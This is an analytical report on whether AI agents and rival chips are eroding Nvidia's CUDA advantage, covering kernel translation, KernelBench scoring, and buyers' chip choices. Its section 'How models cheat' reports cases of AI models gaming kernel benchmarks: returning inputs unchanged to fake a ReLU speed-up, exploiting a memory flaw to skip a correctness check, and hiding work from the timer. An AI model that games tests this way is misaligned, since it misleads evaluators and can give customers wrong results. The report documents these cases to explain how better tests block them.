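The following simplified code, written for Nvidia's groups of 32 threads, adds up one number, `x`, from each thread:

```
for (int d = 16; d > 0; d /= 2)
    x += shuffle_down(x, d);
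if (threadIdx.x % warpSize == 0)
    atomicAdd(total, x);
```

The function `shuffle_down` fetches the number held by the thread *d* places further along in the same group. After steps of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first thread holds the sum of 32 numbers. In the last two lines, the first thread of each group adds its sum to the total. `warpSize` is the chip's group size.

Suppose 64 threads each hold the number 1. On an Nvidia chip, they form two groups that each add 32, for a total of 64. On an AMD chip with groups of 64, they form one group, but its first thread still adds up only 32 numbers, so the total is 32. The program finishes without reporting an error.

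The fix is to start *d* at half of `warpSize`, but a translator that only replaces names won't make that change. In real code, the shuffle function also takes a mask showing which threads take part, with 32 bits in CUDA and 64 in HIP. A compiler can flag a mask of the wrong size, but it won't flag the number 16, which is valid code. AMD's new MI455X uses groups of 32, so this fault should become rarer.

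A translator can produce safer code that runs more slowly, and the size of the slowdown can depend on the chip. It could use only 32 threads in each group of 64, which leaves half the arithmetic units idle. Or it could avoid shuffles and pass the numbers through the chip's shared memory, with all the threads waiting for each other after every step. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (Abraham and Okoli, 2026) tested a sum without shuffles on two chips. On Nvidia's T4, it ran at 62.5% of the speed of the version with shuffles, compared with 97.8% on Apple's M1.

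Matrix multiplication is harder to carry over. Abraham and Okoli list matrix instructions among the features that are incompatible between chipmakers, because each maker's instructions work on blocks of different shapes and move data differently. The fastest CUDA kernels depend on these instructions. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run even on Nvidia's own next generation of chips, so a translator that made it run on AMD's would still lose most of the speed it was written for. Translation works best for the large amount of ordinary CUDA code that has to run correctly but doesn't have to be the fastest.

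### Nvidia's ban on translation

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit prohibits users from decompiling or reverse engineering the output of its tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause has been in the online licence since at least 2021.

The clause is aimed at methods like ZLUDA's, because the output of the tools means compiled code. It doesn't cover HIPIFY or SCALE when they translate source code that a company wrote itself, and it binds only people who accepted the licence. Lawyers could also argue over whether translating PTX as a program loads counts as reverse engineering. European Union law allows some decompiling to make programs work together, even if a contract forbids it.

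Nvidia doesn't seem to have sued anyone over the clause. ZLUDA's best-known legal trouble came from AMD. Andrzej Janik began the project while working at Intel, and AMD then funded it for two years. He published the code in early 2024 but withdrew it that August, after AMD's lawyers said the permission he had received by email wasn't binding. He later rebuilt ZLUDA from an older version with a different backer. The clause may protect Nvidia even without a lawsuit, since a cautious company could decide that a translator of uncertain legality isn't worth the risk.

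### Language models as translators

A language model can in principle do what these tools can't, such as recognise that the 16 in the sum means half a group. But it needs examples to learn from, and programmers rarely publish fast versions of the same kernel for two kinds of chip. *HPCTransCompile* (Lv, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a compiler called TVM to generate such pairs automatically. Training language models on these pairs improved the speed ratio of their translations by 43.8% on average. The experiments covered only translation from CUDA to CPUs, so they provide little evidence about moving a kernel to a rival's accelerator.

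*Kaizen* (2026) reports that the best model translated scientific software correctly from CUDA into OpenMP, a standard for parallel programs, 79% of the time. That would be good enough for a first draft but not for a finished product. If a program had ten kernels, each with an independent 79% chance of being translated correctly, the whole program would be correct only about 9% of the time.

Translation has an advantage over writing new software because the old program supplies the correct answers. *Kaizen* runs the original and the translation on the same inputs and compares the results. The team still needs inputs that expose the faults. The faulty sum above, for example, would give the right answer in any test where the second half of the numbers were all zero.

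### How KernelBench keeps score

Much of the evidence on AI's ability to write kernels comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that researchers at Stanford released in 2025. For each one, a language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement in CUDA. The problems consist of 100 single operators, 100 chains of operators and 50 complete neural networks.

The benchmark runs both programs on random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance. It then measures how long each takes. The speed-up on a problem is

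PyTorch's time / the new kernel's time

so a result above 1 means that the new kernel is faster. To summarise many problems, researchers usually give the geometric mean, in which a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it average out to 1. They also report the share of problems on which the model's kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard version of the test overstated the models' performance because it compared their kernels with PyTorch doing full 32-bit arithmetic. On recent Nvidia chips, one line of code switches PyTorch to TF32, a slightly less precise format that makes matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast. A model could therefore appear to have written an excellent kernel when it had only called cuBLAS with TF32 turned on.

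The researchers switched on TF32 for PyTorch as well, and tested the kernels on larger, smaller and negative inputs. They gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem on an Nvidia H200, without letting them run or revise their code. GPT-5.5 performed best, but its average speed-up fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88.

| Problems | GPT-5.5's correct kernels | Correct and faster than PyTorch | Average speed-up of correct kernels |
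|---|---|---|---|
| Single operators | 99% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operators | 99% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Complete networks | 96% | 32% | 0.92 |

The model wrote correct kernels for nearly every problem, so on this kind of test correctness is almost no longer an obstacle, though speed still is. But an average speedup below 1 understates the kernels' usefulness, because a developer could use the ones that beat PyTorch and keep PyTorch's own for everything else. On chains of operators, that would speed up about two thirds of the problems. Some of the faster kernels use more memory, as did 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels.

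Systems that can test and revise their kernels do better, although the comparisons often favor them. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects published results for the chains of operators. STARK solved every problem and averaged 2.69 times PyTorch's speed on an A100, while QiMeng-Kernel averaged 1.22 times on an A100 and 1.28 times on an H100. These speedups are relative to PyTorch's eager mode, and `torch.compile` would usually have been harder to beat.

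*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a harder test, Atrex-Bench, with 30 operators taken from records of a working inference service. The benchmark compares each kernel's speed with the fastest the chip's memory and arithmetic units allow. With the most important operators weighted more heavily, six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of that limit. They mainly lacked specialist knowledge rather than coding ability. The team then built an agent with a library of expert advice and reference kernels. In a case study, it wrote kernels in FlyDSL, a kernel language for AMD's GPUs, that matched or beat ones engineers had tuned by hand for production. This kind of success therefore isn't limited to CUDA.

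Newer benchmarks test other skills. *KernelGenBench* (2026) covers several hardware platforms, and *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into a fast kernel. Zhang and colleagues tested models from May 2026 or earlier. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results are a better guide to how models fail than to what the best ones can do now.

### How models cheat

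The simplest trick that Zhang and colleagues found involved ReLU, an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input as it was if it had the same shape as the test input. The kernel passed the benchmark with a reported 374-fold speed-up, but failed on negative inputs.

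In February 2025, Sakana AI of Tokyo announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations run 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders soon found that some of the kernels were slow or wrong, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory to avoid the correctness check. *LLM4LLM* lists much more modest results for the same system, which solved 82% of the chains of operators and averaged 1.36 times PyTorch's speed on an H100.

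Models can also write code that produces falsely low timings. A CPU sends work to a GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer must track the right queue of work. In 2025, the CUDA-L1 team reported that about a third of the system's early kernels had put their work in an extra queue that the timer didn't track. Suiche's *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, published in July 2026, describes another case, on Nvidia's B200.

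Better tests can block each of these tricks once somebody has noticed it. Zhang and colleagues found that inputs designed to catch shortcuts affected 11.6% of the problems, while the fairer PyTorch baseline affected 21.2% and caused most of the fall in GPT-5.5's score. For a company moving its own code, cheating may be more dangerous than unimpressive speed, which only costs money, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation can give customers wrong answers.

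### Anthropic's weekend on AMD

The most striking results on non-Nvidia chips come from companies rather than benchmarks. At an AMD event in July 2026, Tom Brown of Anthropic described moving one of its leading models to AMD's MI355X. According to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the team had expected a big project, but one engineer left Claude working on it over a weekend, on a rack supplied by AMD. By Monday, Claude had the model running, and a chart showed the model's speed rising throughout the weekend.

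Anthropic gave investors a similar example, possibly from the same project, in November, before its planned share sale. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Claude took about three days to do work that could otherwise have taken up to 12 months, and wrote nearly all the kernels by itself. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) gives the usual time as six months.

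The three days covered prompt processing for one internal model, at a usable speed. They didn't include writing the answer, which strains a chip's memory much more, and "usable" could be well short of what the MI355X can do. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells Claude and AMD (2026) has promised to invest up to $5 billion in the company. Even so, the example is better evidence that switching costs have fallen than any KernelBench score, because it was a working system at a large laboratory that is willing to buy AMD's chips in large numbers.

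### What did Infinity build in ten hours?

Jeremy Nixon's company, Infinity, sells an AI agent called Ignition that writes the software for new chips. Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher, told Business Insider that Infinity used coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip maker d-Matrix in 10 hours, according to 凤凰网. He considers this proof that Nvidia is losing one of its biggest competitive advantages.

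Infinity's more detailed statements describe a much smaller result. SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026) reports that, within 10 hours, the software reached up to 92% of the theoretical peak speed of d-Matrix's Corsair chip on matrix multiplication, with the work divided among the chip's 32 computing units. That is only one operation, though the most important one. Webull's *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding* says the 10 hours began when Infinity first got access to the hardware.

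Running complete models took longer, but Infinity had Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 working on Corsair within 10 days. Besides matrix multiplication, this required attention, the choice of each next token, and a memory of earlier tokens. Barchart's *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days* relays a later announcement in which Nixon said that Infinity had built "a large part of an alternative to CUDA" in a matter of weeks, a more careful claim than a CUDA-like stack in 10 hours.

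Ignition also built tools to support this work, though people decided which ones it should make. One measures how long each of the chip's instructions takes. A compiler called MemoryScope searches for the best place to keep each piece of data, and a checker looks for memory errors before the program runs. Another tool pauses the model at different stages to find where its numbers go wrong. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that Infinity compares results "bit-for-bit" and checks whether one part of a program overwrites another's data.

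These checks are sensible, but outsiders haven't repeated them. d-Matrix's *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026) confirms that Qwen3 runs on the chip from start to finish, but attributes the timings to Infinity. It doesn't give a speed for the complete model, and a model can run correctly but slowly even if its matrix multiplications reach 92% of the peak.

The project also left out most of what CUDA does. Corsair is an inference chip, so Infinity didn't need software for training. Three language models use a small part of PyTorch's hundreds of operators and none of CUDA's libraries for simulation or image processing. The work doesn't let existing CUDA programs run on Corsair. Before the project, d-Matrix already offered its own software, Aviator, which works with PyTorch and Triton.

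Still, getting three models to run on an unusual chip in 10 days is impressive. Chris Lattner of Modular argues that agents will struggle with chip software because they have so few public examples to learn from. There must have been very few for Corsair, but Ignition got around the shortage by experimenting on the chip.

### Who checks the code?

Bing Xu, who left Nvidia in April 2026 to found the software start-up INT21, thinks agents can write code quickly but that "verification is the biggest bottleneck", according to The Next Web. He expects this bottleneck to help Nvidia, because agents work better with tools for finding errors and measuring speed, and CUDA has the most mature ones. Lattner agrees that agents make chip software easier to build, but calls the hype "very overblown" because writing code is a small part of the job compared with tuning it for production.

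Suppose that $3 million of the $5 million switching cost assumed earlier goes to writing kernels and $2 million to testing and tuning the whole system. If agents cut the cost of writing kernels by 90%, the total would fall to $2.3 million, and the discount a buyer of 500 chips would need to make switching worthwhile would fall from $10,000 to $4,600 per chip. Even if writing kernels became free, the total would still be $2 million, or $4,000 per chip.

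Infinity's project partly supports Xu. Much of Ignition's work on Corsair went into building profilers, debuggers and memory checkers, which a CUDA developer can download from Nvidia. But the project suggests that agents can build these tools in weeks, even for a chip with few users.

A tool made for CUDA may also be easy to adapt to another company's chips. *LARK* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to help language models reason about the kernels they write. Its developers first described how Nvidia's chips behave, then extended the system to AMD's HIP. The extension needed less than half as much code as the CUDA version, and about 91% of the lines in its translator were identical. The main change to the shared chip description was to allow groups of 64 threads instead of 32. HIP was designed to resemble CUDA, so adapting LARK to a TPU would take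 more work.

### Do agents help Nvidia just as much?

Nvidia executives say AI agents are good for CUDA. Ian Buck told Computer Weekly that AI-written code is "actually accelerating CUDA adoption", because agents write and tune CUDA kernels and can use its libraries. Ankit Patel, who runs Nvidia's developer programme, says the company also uses agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely.

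There is plenty of evidence that agents work well on Nvidia's chips. The software company Cursor had a group of agents write kernels in CUDA C and PTX, which they tested, debugged and tuned without help from a developer. Infinity's agent can help Nvidia's customers too. After a day of tuning by the agent, Infinity's software ran the small model Qwen3-8B 34% faster than vLLM on a single H100, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI* reports a rise from about 1,400 to more than 20,000 tokens a second in what was probably the same test. These figures imply that vLLM ran at about 15,000 tokens a second, so most of the rise only brought Infinity's software level with vLLM.

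However, the same help from agents would benefit a company with worse software but good hardware more, because no kernel can exceed the speed of the hardware. In the 2024 tests of matrix multiplication, Nvidia's H100 reached 73% of its rated speed and AMD's MI300X only 47%. If agents had brought both to 85%, the H100 would have sped up by 16% and the MI300X by 81%. AMD's chip would have gone from 14% slower than Nvidia's to 32% faster.

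AMD's *GEAK V3* presents an agent that tunes kernels in HIP, Triton and FlyDSL and can change several files of a project together. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is better placed to use such agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read them and find out why something is slow. An agent outside Nvidia can't read the source code of Nvidia's cuBLAS library and can only measure how it performs. But language models have seen far more CUDA than HIP. The Shenzhen team that adapted DeepSeek's model found agents less useful on Huawei's chips, also because models had seen less code for them.

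The gap should therefore narrow most for older operations, because every chip maker's agents can work on them until little speed is left to gain. Nvidia's head start will then matter little. The gap will narrow less for new models and new chips. Nvidia's engineers know about its next GPU before anyone else, so their agents can start tuning for it while rivals are still working on the last one. Xu says Nvidia, his former employer, is "not sleeping", and thinks the outcome depends on whether competitors catch up faster than it moves into new areas.

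Agents that write kernels also can't supply the hardware in Nvidia's system, such as the links that connect 72 chips in a rack. Even d-Matrix, whose chip Nixon offers as proof that CUDA can be replaced, has adopted NVLink Fusion, through which Nvidia provides its links and rack designs for use with other companies' chips.

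## What have the largest buyers done, and can others follow?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all run some of their AI on chips that don't use CUDA, and all six still use Nvidia's. Google and Anthropic have moved the most work off CUDA. OpenAI has announced more alternatives than anyone, but most of them are still orders or plans.

| Company | Training now | Inference now | On order or planned |
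|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | TPU | More TPUs, and Nvidia GPUs for its cloud |
| Anthropic | Mainly TPU | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia | TPUs on a very large scale, and a chip of its own |
| OpenAI | Mainly Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia, with some Cerebras | AMD GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and its own Jalapeño chip |
| Meta | Mainly Nvidia | Nvidia, its own MTIA and some TPUs | AMD GPUs |
| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia | Nvidia and its own Maia 200 | Computing from Cerebras |
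| Amazon | Trainium and Nvidia | Trainium and Nvidia | More of both |

### Google and Amazon

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, so those models hardly depend on CUDA. Yet *Why Alphabet and Amazon Will Always Need Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026) says that Google and Amazon both still pay Nvidia enormous sums, and attributes this to a supply bottleneck and to Nvidia's software. The software matters mostly because both companies rent out chips, and many of their cloud customers have programs written for Nvidia's. A cloud company may therefore still have to buy Nvidia's GPUs even if its own models don't need CUDA.

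Amazon has made progress since 2024, when its largest customers hardly used Trainium. *Rubin缩水背后，英伟达的CUDA神话正在松动*, a mid-2026 article by 研外之意 on a Chinese financial site, says Amazon reported more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium in the first quarter of 2026. Bedrock, Amazon's service for companies that use finished models, does most of its inference on Trainium. But the customers behind those commitments include OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford their own kernel writers, so the total is little evidence of what ordinary cloud customers think of the chip.

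### Anthropic's three suppliers

Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading laboratory that doesn't depend on CUDA. SemiAnalysis wrote in June that Claude was trained on TPUs and that much of Claude Code's inference ran on Trainium. 研外之意 ranks Nvidia's GPUs third, behind both, and says they are used mainly for exploratory research. The article relies partly on figures from 2025, so the proportions may have changed. Using Nvidia's chips for exploratory research makes sense, though, because they are still the easiest to try new operations on.

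JAX, software that runs on both GPUs and Google's TPUs, made Anthropic's move to TPUs easier, but money and spare chips from suppliers made it attractive. Google offered up to a million chips under a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

Reports that Anthropic has committed about $400 billion to TPUs come from its share prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Google's chips, reaches that total by adding three amounts:

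- $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google
- $114.5 billion promised to Google Cloud
- $125–150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031

Only the leases are both signed and certain to pay for TPUs. The prospectus doesn't specify how much of the Google Cloud money will go to TPUs, and the last amount is an estimate of possible spending. Anthropic's firm commitment to TPUs is therefore between $161 billion and $276 billion, or about a fifth to a third of its nearly $800 billion in computing commitments, less than the half that Parekh calculates. Even the lower amount averages $32 billion a year, which is too large to be an experiment.

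Anthropic may eventually rely less on its suppliers' chip designs. Parekh reports that the company has told investors that a new team of 15 people is using Claude to help design custom chips.

### OpenAI's orders and plans

AI companies often measure large chip orders in gigawatts, based on how much electrical power the chips will draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and to develop 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators with Broadcom. In effect, AMD offered to pay much of OpenAI's switching cost by giving it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the two companies met certain targets.

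OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to design it and get it ready for manufacture, with help from OpenAI's models. It runs only OpenAI's models and isn't meant for training. OpenAI hopes it will cut the cost of inference by 30–50%, and planned to start using it by the end of the year. A chip like this avoids most of the software problems that AMD and Google face, because OpenAI knows which models are coming next and only has to support the kernels for its own models, not hundreds of PyTorch operators and other people's code.

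OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is less certain. The company began renting them through Google Cloud in 2025. After Nvidia responded with a new deal, OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The Information reported in October 2026 that OpenAI now intends to buy them, on undisclosed terms. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its frontier models for training and inference on TPUs. This one vacancy is weak evidence that the company is past the trial stage, though Parekh reads it as proof. The 2025 episode suggests that showing interest in TPUs can also help a buyer get better terms from Nvidia.

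OpenAI remains heavily committed to Nvidia. Jensen Huang wrote in August that OpenAI would spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia's servers through 2030. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for a data centre project in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI has moved some of its inference to Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and specialises in very fast answers. SemiAnalysis' *cerebras faster tokens please* describes a 750-megawatt deal and attributes Cerebras's recent success to customers' willingness to pay more for speed. A small discount on a GPU wouldn't bring these customers back to Nvidia, because they didn't leave to save money.

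### Meta and Microsoft

Meta already uses Google's TPUs to serve models to its users. The Tom's Hardware article *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta uses a version of the SGLang serving engine built for PyTorch, and that most models don't need to be rewritten in JAX. Neither Meta nor Google has published how many TPUs this involves. Meta is also unusually well prepared to use TPUs, since it created PyTorch and helped Google build TorchTPU.

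Meta has mostly used its own MTIA chips for steady work such as recommending posts and moderating content. It has also agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, though it could end up with fewer.

Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026. In November it signed a cloud deal with Cerebras. Cerebras's customers have now committed to $26.1 billion of future purchases, according to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026). Cerebras has yet to build much of the capacity it needs to meet those commitments. Microsoft was slower than Google and Amazon to produce its own AI chips, and there is little public evidence that it has moved any large training run off Nvidia's chips.

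### Has CUDA lost 70% of frontier training?

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, estimates that CUDA lost about 70% of its share of frontier training, the training of the most advanced models, in 24 months. This is hard to reconcile with what the companies are doing. Of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, only Google and Anthropic train mainly on chips other than Nvidia's. Google was already training Gemini on TPUs in 2023, so it doesn't count toward the loss. Even if Anthropic's whole move happened within the 24 months, CUDA went from three of the four developers to two, which by that count is a loss of a third of its share.

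A count weighted by computing power could show a larger loss for CUDA. For its share to be down to 30%, Google and Anthropic would have to do 70% of the four companies' training between them. That is possible, but none of the four publishes the figures to check it. Most of OpenAI's and Meta's alternatives don't support Feldman's case, because Jalapeño, MTIA and Meta's TPUs do inference, and AMD has yet to deliver most of the gigawatts that OpenAI and Meta ordered.

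Feldman's company, Cerebras, sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, which gives him a reason to choose a high number. His interests became more mixed in December 2026, when Nvidia announced a multiyear collaboration to combine its chips and Dynamo software with Cerebras's for AI agents.

### What does the JPMorgan figure measure?

Michael Cembalest's estimate that Nvidia has 39% of the leading laboratories' contracted computing is better grounded, but it covers future computing. 东方财富网 reports the rest of his breakdown as 24% for custom chips from Broadcom, 16% for TPUs, 15% for AMD's GPUs and 6% for Trainium. The "only 28%" quoted from the same note can't be Nvidia's share of these contracts, and no combination of the other categories adds up to it.

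OpenAI's two agreements of October 2025 seem to account for nearly all of Broadcom's and AMD's shares. If Broadcom's 10 gigawatts is 24% of the total, the total is about 42 gigawatts. If AMD's 6 gigawatts is 15%, the total is 40. These results are so close that the estimate probably counts both agreements in full. Without them, Nvidia's share would be 39/61, or 64%.

So the fall to 39% depends largely on whether OpenAI carries out two plans. It may well do so, but it could also delay them, run short of money or move some of the spending back to Nvidia.

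Estimates of actual sales show a slower decline. 研外之意 cites the research firm Silicon Analysts, which puts Nvidia's share of accelerator revenue at about 75% now, down from a peak of 87%. But sales figures can miss or undervalue much of the computing that never used CUDA, because Google doesn't sell TPUs to itself.

### When does a port pay?

The earlier comparison of a switching cost with a discount also works with yearly spending. Suppose that moving software to another chip and maintaining it there, called a port, costs *C* a year however many chips run it, and that the other chip saves a fraction *s* of what the company would otherwise spend on chips, *X*. The port pays when

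*s* × *X* > *C*, or *X* > *C*/*s*

If a port costs a company $50 million a year and saves 20% of its chip spending, the company has to spend more than $250 million a year on chips to gain anything.

| Yearly chip spending | Saved on chips | Gain or loss after the port |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | −$48 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | −$30 million |
| $250 million | $50 million | 0 |
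| $1 billion | $200 million | +$150 million |
| $32 billion | $6.4 billion | +$6.35 billion |

The last row uses the yearly average of Anthropic's TPU leases. At that scale, a $50 million port pays for itself if the new chips are 0.16% cheaper. A frontier lab's port probably costs more, because the lab has more code and changes it constantly. But even at $500 million a year, the chips would need to be only 1.6% cheaper.

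This calculation assumes that all the work moves off Nvidia's chips. If only half can move, because research stays on them, the threshold doubles to $500 million. If AI agents cut the cost of a port to $10 million a year, it would pay for itself at companies that spend more than $50 million. Many more companies could then switch, though a hospital that spends $1 million still couldn't.

The formula leaves out some other advantages of large buyers. Suppliers help them with the port because a single customer may buy gigawatts of chips. AMD, for example, lent Anthropic a rack and offered OpenAI shares. Large buyers can also profit from a port they barely use. A company that spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia chips and could credibly leave might get a 10% discount, saving $100 million after spending $50 million on the port. Nobody outside these negotiations knows how often Nvidia gives such discounts.

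Large buyers also get scarce chips first. According to 研外之意, Nvidia has over 60% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes both companies' chips, while AMD has about 11%. OpenAI's and Meta's orders could take much of AMD's output for years. A smaller company may therefore be able to get only Nvidia's chips, even if it has solved its software problems.

### Why smaller clouds stay with Nvidia

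Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that build data centres and rent out the chips inside. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in its latest quarter, while neoclouds and AI laboratories bought $47.5 billion. He argues that neoclouds and laboratories are valuable to Nvidia because they don't build competing chips. The neoclouds still don't, but OpenAI now does, and Anthropic has started to design its own.

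The neoclouds are tied to Nvidia by financing as well as by their customers' CUDA code. Parekh reports that, as of July 2026, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres. For example, it may promise to pay a landlord if a neocloud defaults on its lease, or to buy computing capacity that nobody else rents. This reduces the risk to lenders, who then charge less interest. Nvidia has also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies, which helps them cover costs that lenders won't finance.

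A loan guarantee from Nvidia can offset much of the savings from buying a rival's cheaper chips. For example, a neocloud that borrows $1 billion at 8% to buy Nvidia's GPUs, with Nvidia guaranteeing the loan, pays $80 million a year in interest. If a rival's chips cost 20% less, the neocloud needs to borrow only $800 million, but at 13% without a guarantee, it pays $104 million a year. Over four years, the extra interest cancels $96 million of the $200 million discount, not counting the cost of moving software. The 13% rate is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since the yield on CoreWeave's bonds went above 15% in October.

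After Huang resigned in November, an executive at one neocloud told The Information that the company had avoided Google's and AMD's chips for fear of offending him but was now considering them, according to Parekh. Huang has since returned, so the company may have reconsidered. One anonymous executive may not represent dozens of companies, but the remark is a reason not to treat every loyal customer as evidence for CUDA.

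Neoclouds can leave Nvidia when another company provides the money and customers. Fluidstack runs TPUs in its data centres, and Google has guaranteed some of its lease payments, much as Nvidia does for other neoclouds. Tunguz thinks Nvidia took a risk when it tightened its financing terms this autumn. Neoclouds' share of Nvidia's data centre sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, though a change that small could easily be chance.

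### Can companies avoid the port altogether?

Most companies don't need to choose a chip. A hospital that summarises its records with Claude sends text to Anthropic or to a cloud service such as Bedrock and gets text back. The provider decides whether it runs the model on a TPU, a Trainium or an Nvidia chip, and the hospital probably never finds out which.

| What the customer does | Who handles the chip's software | What the customer has to move |
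|---|---|---|
| Uses a finished model through a service | The model's provider | Nothing |
| Runs a standard open model on rented chips | Mostly the serving engine's developers | Settings, and tests of speed and accuracy |
| Trains its own PyTorch model | The framework's developers and the customer | Some code, and more if it needs unusual operators |
| Runs its own CUDA programs | The customer | Most of the performance-critical code |

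Model services weaken CUDA's protection without anybody rewriting a program. Porting software from CUDA to other chips would cost too much for a small company with its own GPUs. If the company pays for a model service instead, its spending goes to a laboratory that can justify switching chips to save 1% or 2%. Nvidia may still supply the chips, but it has to compete against TPUs and Trainium.

A customer that rents TPUs doesn't have to buy machines or build a data centre, but it still has to get its software to run on the chip. That may now take very little work for a popular model in vLLM, but a bank with its own CUDA kernels would have to rewrite them.

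Rented TPUs are also becoming easier to find, although large customers are again getting access first. In 2027, Oracle will become the first major cloud company other than Google to offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs, which have separate versions for training and inference. The Information reports that they will go to large customers Oracle and Google share. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October that demand was coming from financial institutions and other businesses as well as AI laboratories. Google said TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth but published no figure for them, so it is unclear how much those businesses are buying.

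### Universities and governments

A university research group is poorly placed to pay for porting its code from CUDA. If it buys eight accelerators at $30,000 each, a 20% discount saves $48,000, enough for about five weeks of work by an engineer who costs $500,000 a year. A doctoral student costs far less, but would do no research during five weeks of porting. Google lends some researchers TPUs free of charge, but they still have to port their code. Porting is hardest in fields that depend on unusual operations, such as atomistic machine learning.

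Governments can solve this by paying for a port once and sharing it among many users. The US Department of Energy chose AMD's GPUs for two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, and Intel's for a third, Aurora. It also funded the Exascale Computing Project, in which laboratories and universities spent seven years adapting scientific programs and libraries to these machines. Finland's LUMI supercomputer also uses AMD's GPUs, while Germany's JUPITER uses Nvidia's.

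These machines are evidence that even users with a lot of their own code can leave CUDA if someone plans the move years ahead and pays for it. Few companies could copy the method, because competitors seldom share their code. But companies do benefit from some of the results, because the project also paid for open-source libraries that let one program run on GPUs from several makers.

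## How much of Nvidia's dominance does CUDA explain?

The large buyers' moves to other chips haven't yet reduced Nvidia's sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, with a gross margin of about 75%. CUDA helps Nvidia charge high prices, but so do its faster chips, its whole-rack systems, its reserved supplies, its financing of customers and a shortage of AI chips. Because all of these raise sales and margins, it is hard to say how much is due to CUDA.

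### The quarter to October 2026

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of the products, such as manufacturing, memory and assembly. Those costs don't include research or most software engineers' pay.

| | Quarter to October 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | +103% |
| Data centre revenue | $107.6 billion | +110% |
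| From hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | +71% |
| From other data centre customers | $47.5 billion | +195% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | +1.4 points |

The split between customers comes from Tunguz. Nvidia calls the smaller group "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise", and it includes ordinary companies as well as neoclouds and AI laboratories. The growth rates imply that hyperscalers' share of data centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56% in a year. Several hyperscalers make their own chips, so their slower growth is consistent with them moving work away from Nvidia, although they still spent 71% more than a year earlier.

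Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of only 71–72% for the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Because that quarter has an extra week, revenue would rise by 12% in total but by about 4% per week. The forecast excludes any sales of AI chips for data centres in China.

Rising costs seem to be the main reason for the lower margin. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that these costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, cites memory prices and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems. A rack contains many parts that Nvidia has to buy from other companies, and it may earn less on those than on its own chips.

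Nvidia's managers don't expect demand to weaken. They raised their forecast of fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. If the current quarter goes as planned, 75% growth would mean sales of about $740 billion.

### How can share fall while sales double?

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from 39% to 87%, mostly because they count different things.

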